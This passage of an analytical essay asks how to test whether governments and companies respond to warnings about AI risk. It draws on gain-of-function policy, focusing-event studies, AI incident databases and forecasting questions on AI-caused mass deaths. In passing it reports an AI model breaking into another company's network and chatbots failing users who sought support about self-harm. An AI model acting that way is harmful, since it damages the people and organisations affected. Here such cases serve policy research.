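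The evidence that a warning led to the export controls of June 2026 is closer to conclusive, because the account of Amazon's tip to the administration identifies the warning, who received it and what they did about it. If internal records confirmed that account, a tester would hardly need a statistical baseline.

### Responses outside the window

Some responses come after the tester has stopped looking. On September 10, 2026, 51 days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face incident, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company. A tester would have missed the inquiry with a 30-day window but recorded it with a 60-day window. Hawley also cited recent warnings about the existential risk of AI, so the tester can't attribute the inquiry to the incident alone.

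Longer windows catch more late responses, but they also let in more actions that would have happened anyway. At an average of two binding measures per quarter, the chance of at least one is 86% in any given quarter and more than 99.9% over a full year. A tester who checks only whether any government acted within a year will almost always find that one did. Anyone who extends the window therefore has to extend the baseline to match, comparing the 12 months after the warning with 12 ordinary months.

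It helps to choose several time windows in advance, perhaps 30 days, six months and two years, and to publish the result for each. Until the last window closes, the right entry for a warning with no response is "no response by this date" rather than "ignored", because a response could still come.

Intermediate steps can give an earlier indication of a response. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that lung cancer would be a poor measure of a smoking ban's effect, because the disease takes a long and variable time to develop. They suggest measuring how many people smoke instead. The equivalent for a legislature is to count new bills, substantial amendments and committee votes. SB 3312 was on the public record five months before Pritzker signed SB 315. These steps don't constrain anyone, so they shouldn't count as full responses, but if they increase after a warning, that would be a reason to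 keep the case open.

Late responses also distort the results for later warnings. If a legislature takes two years to act on one incident, its law may appear a few weeks after a second incident. A careless tester will then wrongly record the first incident as an ignored warning and the second as a heeded one.

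## The record from other technologies and disasters

People who expect institutions to ignore future warnings about AI often argue from older disasters, because institutions have had only a few years to respond to warnings about AI. Soares made the best-known argument of this kind in October 2022. Governments have since done some of what he said they had failed to do, which partly tests his argument.

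### Soares's argument and the replies

Soares compared restraining AI with banning gain-of-function research, laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The aims of this research include predicting how viruses will evolve and designing vaccines, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start a pandemic.

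The argument has four steps.

1. COVID-19 was a warning about pandemics. It cost trillions of dollars and, by Soares's count, tens of millions of lives.
2. Banning gain-of-function research should have been much easier than restraining AI. Governments pay for much of the research, and Soares thought that only a handful of scientists had a stake in it. AI companies stand to make enormous sums by moving fast, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.
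3. Governments still did not ban it. In early 2021 Soares had urged people in effective altruism to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI, and by 2022 he judged that they had tried hard and achieved almost nothing.
4. Governments that fail at the easier task will also fail at the harder one.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a remote chance of COVID-19 having come from a laboratory should have been enough to get the riskiest research banned.

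Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might go well with only small or imprecise help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The second was that the advisers who worried about pandemics in 2021 were young and little known, and would be more senior in 20 years. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but doubted that good advisers make much difference and asked why anyone expected them to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

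A commenter objected that COVID-19 was only one case and named four others in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least forcefully:

- After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress needed ten weeks to pass a law that put airport screening under federal control.
- Before the year 2000, governments and companies repaired software that stored years as two digits (the Y2K problem). The US Commerce Department put the American bill at about $100 billion.
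- In December 1991 Congress created the Nunn-Lugar program, with up to $400 million at first, to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons.
- In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years, and it got there about three years late. Congress later asked for 90% of those over 140 meters by 2020, and by then NASA had found fewer than half.

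The first of these followed a catastrophe, but the others were responses to predictions, so they count against the view that governments never act on a forecast. The commenter suggested that whether governments act depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is, and whether somebody influential has a response ready.

The pandemic gave a British commenter the opposite impression to Soares's, that influencing policy was easy and too few people were trying. Another commenter thought the movement had spent too little and given up too early. Campaigners elsewhere expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, and the second commenter cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices. However, the American record on funding pandemic preparedness was poor. President Biden's Build Back Better plan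 originally included $30 billion for it, but that money was cut during negotiations.

Rob Bensinger, then Soares's colleague, answered that nobody was claiming governments always fail. He thought AI was a harder problem than any that governments had handled well, including Y2K and the aftermath of September 11. He argued that people would need evidence that outsiders can get a government to perform better than any government has before if they were to rely on governments, and that the pandemic had been the best available chance to produce that evidence.

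That is a reasonable defense of Soares's strategy, but it abandons much of the claim that institutions ignore warnings. If success requires the best performance in the history of government, an institution can take a warning seriously, spend $100 billion on it and still fail. The four counterexamples are good evidence against the view that governments do nothing, but not about whether governments will do enough about AI, which is what Bensinger was disputing.

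### Gain-of-function research after 2022

Another commenter asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would noticeably change Soares's estimate of how much a warning shot would help. It was a good question because the commenter specified a response and a deadline before anyone knew the result.

In that year the United States adopted one narrow restriction, a December 2022 spending law that barred the health department from funding foreign entities in "countries of concern" to work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Federal agencies could still fund such work at American universities, so on any strict reading of the question, the answer by October 2023 was no.

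President Trump took the larger step on May 5, 2025, when he signed an executive order on dangerous biological research. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, stopped taking new applications for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June NIH (2025) announced that it would end funding for existing projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest.

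NIH's first suspensions, of about 40 projects in July 2025, went badly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the list. One critic, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, said that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report the dangerous projects they managed. A tester who recorded only "40 projects suspended" would have coded a firm response, even though much of the response missed the risk the warning was about.

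The order also set a deadline of September 2, 2025, for a permanent policy, and the White House published one almost 11 months late, on July 28, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment or recreating an extinct one. It bans federal funding for any project that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is only possible, an agency may fund the project after an independent board has reviewed it and found that the ban does not apply. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

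Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed this as a real prohibition. He has written weekly essays against risky virology since January 2024, and he notes that the ban covers experiments like those that adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. But the American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would hamper work against infectious disease, and according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

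By late 2026 the temporary pause was in force but the permanent system was not. Agencies had until November 17 to issue their guidance. On November 24, Harvard Medical School still had the policy under future changes in the list of regulatory changes it keeps for its researchers, and noted that research NIH had flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements.

The policy also leaves a large gap. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work by American organizations, including privately funded work, would take new legislation. Members of Congress had proposed some in early 2025. One bill would have banned federal research grants to institutions doing certain gain-of-function work, and two others would have created an independent review board, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

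Other countries have done much less. In April 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain planned to change its rules, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, pointed to existing regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Biology*, 2025). A year later the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) warned that technology was accelerating gain-of-function experiments faster than policy could adapt, leaving gaps in oversight. Nineteen countries and Taiwan have laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens, according to CIDRAP's *Biosafety guidance from 9 of 10 selected G20 countries*, so an American funding ban covers only part of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares qualified their concession about American funding in the same way in August 2025, noting that there was little or no global coordination.

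Whether governments ignored the warning therefore depends on who had to do what, and by when.

| Addressee | Deadline | Required response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2023 | Any new legal limit on funding | Met, narrowly |
| United States | October 2023 | No federal money for the riskiest work at home | Not met |
| United States | End of 2025 | A halt to new federal grants for it | Met |
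| United States | End of November 2026 | A permanent ban with its review system running | Partly met |
| United States | End of November 2026 | A ban that includes private research | Not met |
| All governments | End of November 2026 | A coordinated worldwide ban | Not met |

Soares asked for worldwide coordination, so he is still right by his own threshold. But his description of the results as almost nothing is less accurate now. Six years after the pandemic began, the world's largest funder of biomedical research had stopped accepting proposals for the work he wanted banned. Six years is also at the low end of the time that the commenter with campaign experience had said to expect.

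It is harder to say how much of this COVID-19 caused. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the order as protection against laboratory accidents like the one it says "likely caused COVID-19", which is decent evidence of a link. But the government had restricted this research before the pandemic. In October 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, a few months after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Those accidents killed nobody, yet the pause followed them far sooner than the 2025 order followed COVID-19. However, Britschgi writes that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the panel set up to vet the riskiest experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful.

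The long delay most likely happened because people could not agree on what had caused the pandemic, and the disagreement became partisan. Yudkowsky and Soares worried that this had made the problem harder to solve. In the short run it made the problem easier, because the 2024 election brought in a health secretary and an NIH director who both believed that gain-of-function research had created the virus. But the response rests on an executive order and depends on one party's beliefs, so it may not survive the next election. A coder should record how easily a successor could reverse such a response.

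### Studies of focusing events

Single cases are limited evidence, but political scientists have studied many "focusing events", which are sudden events that push an issue onto the political agenda. The standard work, Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

Birkland starts with what he calls potential focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. The definition doesn't require a reaction, so an earthquake that Congress ignored stays in the sample. Most laboratory findings about AI would not qualify, because developers know of them long before anyone else.

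He then measured attention by coverage in *The New York Times* and testimony at congressional hearings, and related it to features of the events such as deaths and damage. He also recorded who testified and what they talked about. Large events tended to raise attention, but what Congress did in response differed greatly between fields, mainly because of who had organized beforehand.

A community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to ask for better building standards and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so hearings after them dwelt mainly on relief for the victims. Oil spills set environmental groups against a strong industry. Congress had argued over liability for spills for well over a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Both sides were also well organized on nuclear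 power, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to much argument in Congress but no comparable law.

Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), examines whether governments learn from these events. Aviation security is one of its more encouraging cases. Congress passed a security law after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and added measures after TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996. The second response was partly a mistake, since investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank rather than a bomb. But legislators could draw on ideas from both rounds in 2001, which helps explain how they could act in ten weeks. Birkland is more skeptical of official "lessons learned" reports. In a 2009 article, he argued that many exist to show that somebody has done something, and that agencies often write them too soon after the event to have learned much.

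These studies explain attention better than they explain laws. One of the best quantitative studies of how disasters affect laws is *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 gun bills from American state legislatures, and over 3,000 resulting laws, from 1990 to 2014. They used difference-in-differences to compare states that had just suffered a mass shooting with states that had not.

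A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state by about 15% over the following year, so a legislature that would normally consider 20 would consider 23. The increase was larger when the shooting got more press coverage. The number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature, but did not change significantly where Democrats did. There was also no significant change in the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

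A tester who counted bills would conclude that legislatures respond to mass shootings, but an advocate of stricter gun control would consider the same record worse than being ignored. Legislators seem to have used the shootings as an occasion to pass laws they already favored. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who hopes that an AI accident will win support for regulation.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If politicians respond to these incentives, they will spend generously on relief and too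 little on prevention, even when they have heard the warnings.

Disasters can also produce very large budgets. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. By 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. But Sputnik showed that a rival was ahead, and the natural response was to build more rockets. If the next alarming AI event is a Chinese breakthrough, the same response would speed up the AI race.

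### How well the comparisons fit AI

Everyone in this debate chose cases by hand. Soares did pick pandemic policy as a test in early 2021, before he knew how it would turn out, but it is only one case and he set no deadline. The commenter who answered him named cases that are famous partly because governments acted, which biases the selection the other way. Neither set of cases is a fair sample, so neither can show how often governments respond.

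The cases are more useful for checking whether the supposed obstacles really hinder action. The table also includes a case that bears directly on Soares's demand for global coordination. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the profitable chemicals that turned out to have caused the hole.

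| Warning | Industry with much to lose | Agreement on the cause when governments acted | Time to a binding response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | Airlines, to some extent | Yes | 10 weeks |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill | Oil shipping | Yes | 17 months |
| Ozone hole | Chemicals | Incomplete | 28 months |
| COVID-19 (gain-of-function research, US only) | Very little | No | 33 months for the narrow limit, 62 for the order |

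Soares assumed that gain-of-function research would be the easy case because so little money was behind it, but it had the slowest response in this small and unrepresentative set. Commercial opposition matters, but agreement about the cause may matter at least as much. If so, the failure to act after COVID-19 is weaker evidence about AI than he thought.

The money at stake in AI is still a serious difference. Neither the oil law nor the ozone treaty closed an industry. The Oil Pollution Act gave shippers until 2015 to retire the last of their single-hulled tankers, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals they had to give up. So there are plenty of precedents for rules that make AI development somewhat more expensive, but hardly any for the halt Soares wants, because nobody can offer the companies a substitute for more capable AI.

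The hopeful comparisons are also weaker because AI develops faster than legislatures act. Seventeen months was quick for Congress, but frontier developers release several models in that time, so a legislature that responds to AI as it did to oil spills could pass a sensible law about obsolete systems. September 11 suggests that legislators move much faster when earlier incidents have left them with ideas ready to use. AI now has some of that preparation in state laws and drafted federal bills. It also has an organized community of researchers who want safeguards, as earthquakes did, but its industry is at least as strong as oil. Oil spills and nuclear power are probably the closest matches among Birkland's four fields, and their outcomes differed.

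AI incidents vary widely in how easily they can be attributed. When a developer finds that its own model broke into another company's network, the cause can be clear within days, unlike the origin of COVID-19. People can more easily dispute what the incident means. Gwern observes that one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug", since by definition nothing terrible happened that time.

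Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies can also explain away larger accidents. They expect any AI that causes a survivable disaster to be much weaker than the kind they fear, so companies can blame a terrorist, or say that the model was too stupid to notice it was being misused and that the remedy is a smarter one. They also compare AI developers unfavorably with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fatal Apollo 1 fire in 1967 and rebuilt the spacecraft. AI developers usually can't explain a failure in that detail, so even a company that takes a warning seriously may not know what to repair.

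Their own precedent for a strong reaction is the invasion of Iraq. Officials who already wanted to invade used September 11 as a justification, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. This case and the gun study, which has much better data, both suggest that a forecast about AI should depend less on how shocking the next accident will be and more on who will be in office when it happens and what they already want to do.

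## What databases of AI incidents show about responses

Both sides in the argument over past disasters picked their own examples, so neither could show how often institutions respond. A database of AI incidents is a fairer sample because its editors choose events for the harm involved, regardless of how anyone responded. But the editors set out to record failures, and they record little about responses.

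### Who responds after an incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied responses in the AI Incident Database. When they downloaded it in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, mostly news stories.

They first sorted all 962 incidents by who developed the AI system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Next they read 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the editors had tagged at least one report as a response. Finally they grouped similar incidents, such as Tesla crashes or deepfake scams, and compared those that drew a response with those that didn't.

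Editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the database's own definition of a response, which is an official public statement from the alleged developer or deployer. Some of the others described what victims, campaigners and legislators did. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. For example, when critics accused Sports Illustrated of running AI-written articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Even in the five official statements, companies promised to learn from the incident without explaining what they would do differently.

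Responses were stronger where organizations faced legal pressure. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents with a tagged response in which one organization had developed and deployed the system and harmed its users. In three, lawmakers held the organization to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the organizations mostly issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. Among government uses of AI, Richards and colleagues found only one response. The Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

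Who is harmed may also affect how a company responds. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist tweets in 2016, the company published a blog post. But when another of its systems harmed an organization, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. Two cases from one company are very weak evidence, and Richards and colleagues call the pattern tentative.

One of the fullest records concerns an incident in which nobody knew who had made or used the AI system. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had circulated over the summer. The editors tagged 21 responses. Parents organized, the police investigated without recovering any images, and a 14-year-old student lobbied in Washington. The state promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues think people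 acted because there was no legal remedy. Before crediting the incident with the bill's reintroduction, a tester would need a baseline for how likely that was without the incident.

They conclude from cases like these that an identifiable responsible party does not by itself bring accountability. Their statistics seem to support the stronger claim that such parties respond less often. The developer and deployer were the same organization in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

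The second pair of figures largely explains the first. When nobody knows who is responsible for an incident, any tagged response must come from someone else, such as a parent or a legislator. Without those incidents, organizations that both developed and deployed the system account for nearly the same share of the database (about 50%) as of the tagged incidents (47%). The weaker conclusion still looks right, because the government cases include wrongful arrests for which everyone knew which agency was responsible, and almost none of them drew a response.

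### Why 48 out of 962 is not a response rate

Of the 962 incidents, 48 (5%) have a tagged response, which does not necessarily mean that institutions ignored the rest. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so they may have missed responses to older incidents. This makes little difference, however, because only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have a tagged response.

The larger problem is that the tag is meant for public statements by developers and deployers, so it can miss new laws, regulators' actions and repairs that a company doesn't announce. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers can collect detailed data on their own incidents, but outsiders cannot analyze it while it stays inside the company. In practice the tag is also too broad, because it includes complaints from victims.

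The record also depends on how long contributors keep looking. One of the database's most active contributors told Richards and colleagues about stopping the search for reports on an incident when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. A contributor who stops then would tend to miss dull news, such as a repair six months later.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the same database and found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, more than ten times the previous figure. The study excluded scams, impersonation and deliberate misuse, which leaves a larger share of cases in which an organization had something to withdraw. It also used software to search the reports for words about recalls, suspensions and shutdowns, and those words can appear in articles that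 report only a demand for a shutdown.

The same method looked for words about remediation and correction, and found evidence of an incident response plan in only 7.3% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with so many withdrawals. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future research to check the coding against expert judgment. The true share of incidents that led to a withdrawal is probably well above 5%, but nobody has measured it reliably.

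They also found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95% of the incidents. When a company catches and repairs a fault before anyone else notices, the incident rarely reaches the database, so the sample leaves out many of the best responses. Companies at least partly complied with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of the few incidents they detected themselves, against 5.3% of the rest. However, much of this gap arises because the coders counted how an incident was detected as part of their measure of compliance.

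### Whether fewer incidents mean a better response

A tester could skip the statements and check whether a type of incident becomes rarer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods that health agencies use to track diseases from incomplete data. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases.

| Phase | Level of risk | Trend |
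|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents | None |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Medium or high | Rising |
| Endemic and unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
| Endemic and mitigated | Medium | Flat or falling |
| Rare and mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |

The level of risk is the distance from that type's average, in standard deviations. For self-driving cars, "low" means more than 0.3 below the average and "high" means at least 0.3 above it. The trend is the slope over three months. Abraham and colleagues first adjust the counts for late reports, media attention and how widely people use the technology, where they have the data.

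These rules can label a harm "mitigated" when nobody has done anything about it. Applied to deepfakes from March 2022 to September 2025, they gave "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues overruled this and called the harm unmitigated, because no intervention had been shown to produce a lasting reduction. When they divided the same years more finely, the rules gave "rare and mitigated" for the months from February 2025, although the database was recording 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the whole period. This happened because they measured risk relative to the supply of deepfake tools, which had grown faster than the incidents. They estimated that supply from how many people had bookmarked eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

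Self-driving cars allow a check against better data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The phases based on the AI Incident Database matched those based on the state's records in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because it includes incidents outside California, while the state counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But most kinds of AI harm have no mandatory records, so someone testing the claim would have to rely on news reports.

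In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's records fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, risk appeared to rise over the following six months because press coverage had surged, although the rise was not statistically significant. Someone using only the database could have coded Cruise's drastic response as a failure. The fall in the state's figures doesn't show that the cars had become safer, because it happened when they were taken off the road.

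Abraham and colleagues also compared deepfake risk in the three months before and after each of 22 policies and other interventions. Risk fell sharply after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020 and rose sharply after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. But in those years the database recorded only one deepfake incident every three to five months, so either result could depend on a single case.

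A fall in reports therefore doesn't show that a response was effective. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models are not enough to assign a phase, and that experts who know the technology should make the final decision.

### False trends

Media attention can make a harm seem to grow when it hasn't. In the deepfake data, months in which Google searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher had about 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Adjusting for searches can hide part of a real increase, because a real wave of deepfakes would also make people search for the word.

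Incident databases can prompt news stories as well as collect them. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

Slow reporting produces false declines in incident counts. Incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to appear in the press reports that the database collects, so any count will be too low for the latest months. Someone who checks three months after a company's response may see a drop that will disappear once the remaining reports arrive.

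Growing use of AI can also hide a successful response. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
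| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share in which it responded badly | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Newer models were much safer when measured by the share of their responses that were bad, but the number of database entries grew sixfold, which suggests the companies did nothing useful. The number of people at risk from a bad response probably still rose, so a tester has to say in advance whether the adequacy threshold applies to the rate of bad responses or to the total number of people at risk.

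The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own models to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of about 59% that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and about 10% that both were rising. The data were too uncertain to classify the remaining cases.

### The missing fields

Missing categories can make even simple questions hard to answer. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched two databases for incidents that affected workers. The OECD's monitor returned 600 American incidents from a 19-month period. The AI Incident Database had no category for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword, read the results and found 57 incidents. Neither database has a category for responses, so anyone looking for those faces the same difficulty in both.

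Sidhu and colleagues point out in their July 2026 review that the European Commission's reporting form has a field for when an incident ended but doesn't define the end, which could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their proposed form uses the day the system returned to normal and has reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. That is worth copying, but the form has no field for earlier warnings, for what the organization did afterwards or for whether the failure happened again. They do ask companies to log later changes to safeguards and oversight, but in monitoring records that outsiders normally can't see.

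The existing category closest to recurrence is the AI Incident Database's "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident. A variant shows that something similar happened again, but not whether the same company had already received a warning about it.

Researchers could use an incident database to test the claim that institutions ignore warnings if the database also had the fields below, with a separate entry for each recipient of a warning. The example uses the case of the security robot that ran into a toddler in a California shopping center.

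| Field | Entry for the robot's maker, Knightscope |
|---|---|
| Date of the warning | July 7, 2016 (known) |
| More serious harm it pointed to | A robot badly injures a child |
| Date the addressee learned of it | July 2016 (estimated) |
| Earlier warnings about the same risk | None, according to the company |
| Relevant plans made before the warning | Unknown |
| Actions, with the date of each and the date it became public | Incident report and apology, July 2016 (estimated) |
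| Kind of action, on the ladder of responses | Acknowledgement, with some investigation |
| Recurrence, with dates | Unknown |
| Amount of use before and after | More than 25,000 miles before; unknown after |
| Date of the last search for new actions | The day a coder last looked |

The shopping center would get its own entry, because it could have removed the robots regardless of what Knightscope did. The date of the last search matters because an empty field can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody checked.

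This record is enough to reject the claim that Knightscope did nothing, because the company apologized and would not have done so without the collision. What the company would have done anyway matters only for repairs, and the record shows no repairs. We can't tell whether Knightscope did enough, because nobody set a threshold and the data on later collisions and mileage are missing.

A repeat collision, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the robots traveled. Suppose they hit someone once every 25,000 miles on average. Even if Knightscope changed nothing, they would have about a 37% chance of covering the next 25,000 miles without hitting anyone. Over 75,000 miles, the chance would fall to about 5%.

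Filling in these fields for a random sample of 100 of one year's new entries, checked after 30 days, six months and two years, would be enough to estimate the share that led to a repair to within about ten percentage points. The sample would still cover only incidents that reached the press, mostly in English. Regulators will receive some reports that never become news, but they may not be able to assemble a better sample. In the EU, companies report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, and those with the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

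## How forecasters have defined an inadequate response

Incident databases don't record whether anyone did enough in response. People who write forecasting questions have to define an "inadequate response" in advance, because otherwise nobody could score predictions about one. The most thorough attempts to do this come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful.

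### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of short-term predictions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewer then asked which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would change that estimate most. Staff at the institute turned the answers into 75 questions, some of which they never finished writing. In question codes such as CX50, the letters identify the interviewee and the digits give the target year (2050).

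Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each and later about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated how likely each question's event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated a few of the shortlisted questions.

From these estimates the institute calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction from the answer:

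VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(¬c) × D(P(U|¬c), P(U))

- c is the event in the question, and ¬c means that it doesn't happen.
- U is extinction caused by AI by 2100.
- P(U|c) is the forecaster's probability of extinction if the event happens.
- D(q, p) measures how far an estimate has moved from p to q. It equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A question has the highest possible value if its answer would tell a forecaster whether extinction will happen. With p = P(U), this maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The institute divides a question's value by the maximum so that it can compare people who start from very different estimates.

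One superforecaster's answers show how the formula works. This person put extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance to CX30, a question about AI systems shutting many people out of banking, voting or travel. If that happened, the estimate of extinction would jump to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%, because the two possibilities have to average out to 0.1%. The formula gives

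0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

The maximum for this forecaster is about 0.0079, so CX30 scores 25%. An event that had a 16% chance of happening and only doubled the risk would score about 1%.

CX30's average score was 3.55%, mostly because of this one person. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers gave CX30 a score of only 1.8%, so the ratings are not very stable either.

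The top question, CX50, scored 6.34% of the maximum, again because of one respondent's strong opinion, this time out of seven. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual shortlisted questions and advise against putting much weight on the ranking, so the study is more useful for its criteria.

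### CX50

CX50 comes true if all of the following happen by 2050:

1. AI systems cause more than one million deaths, either in one incident or in related incidents within a single year.
2. A panel of experts finds that the deaths were not the intention of any humans who had at least nominal control over the AI systems' relevant decisions.
3. Within two years of that, a panel finds that the collective global response so far has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

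This definition sets a numerical threshold for adequacy and a response window. It also includes a baseline, because the panel has to compare the remaining risk with what the risk would have been if nobody had responded.

The 10% figure is ambiguous, however. Suppose the chance of another such disaster within three years was 8%. If the 10% is a share of the risk, the response has to lower the risk to 7.2%. If it means ten percentage points, even a response that removed the risk would count as ineffectual. The question writers must have meant a share, but they should have said so.

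That makes the threshold very low. If AI killed a million people and governments then removed an eighth of the risk, CX50 would be false, though hardly anyone would call the response adequate.

CX50 also can't show how much the response matters. The superforecasters gave CX50 a 6% chance of happening, and on average they would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction by 23 if it did. Nobody asked them for an estimate if AI killed a million people and governments then responded well, so most of the increase may come from the deaths.

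### Other signs of inaction

Several other questions replace the panel's judgment of the response with something easier to observe.

HS40 defines an inadequate response by recurrence. The expert described companies whose AI causes damage on the scale of a major oil spill and that don't respond to feedback. The final criteria are met if a company with a value or revenue of at least $1 billion causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage that would not have occurred without its AI systems, and another event of the same general type follows within five years.

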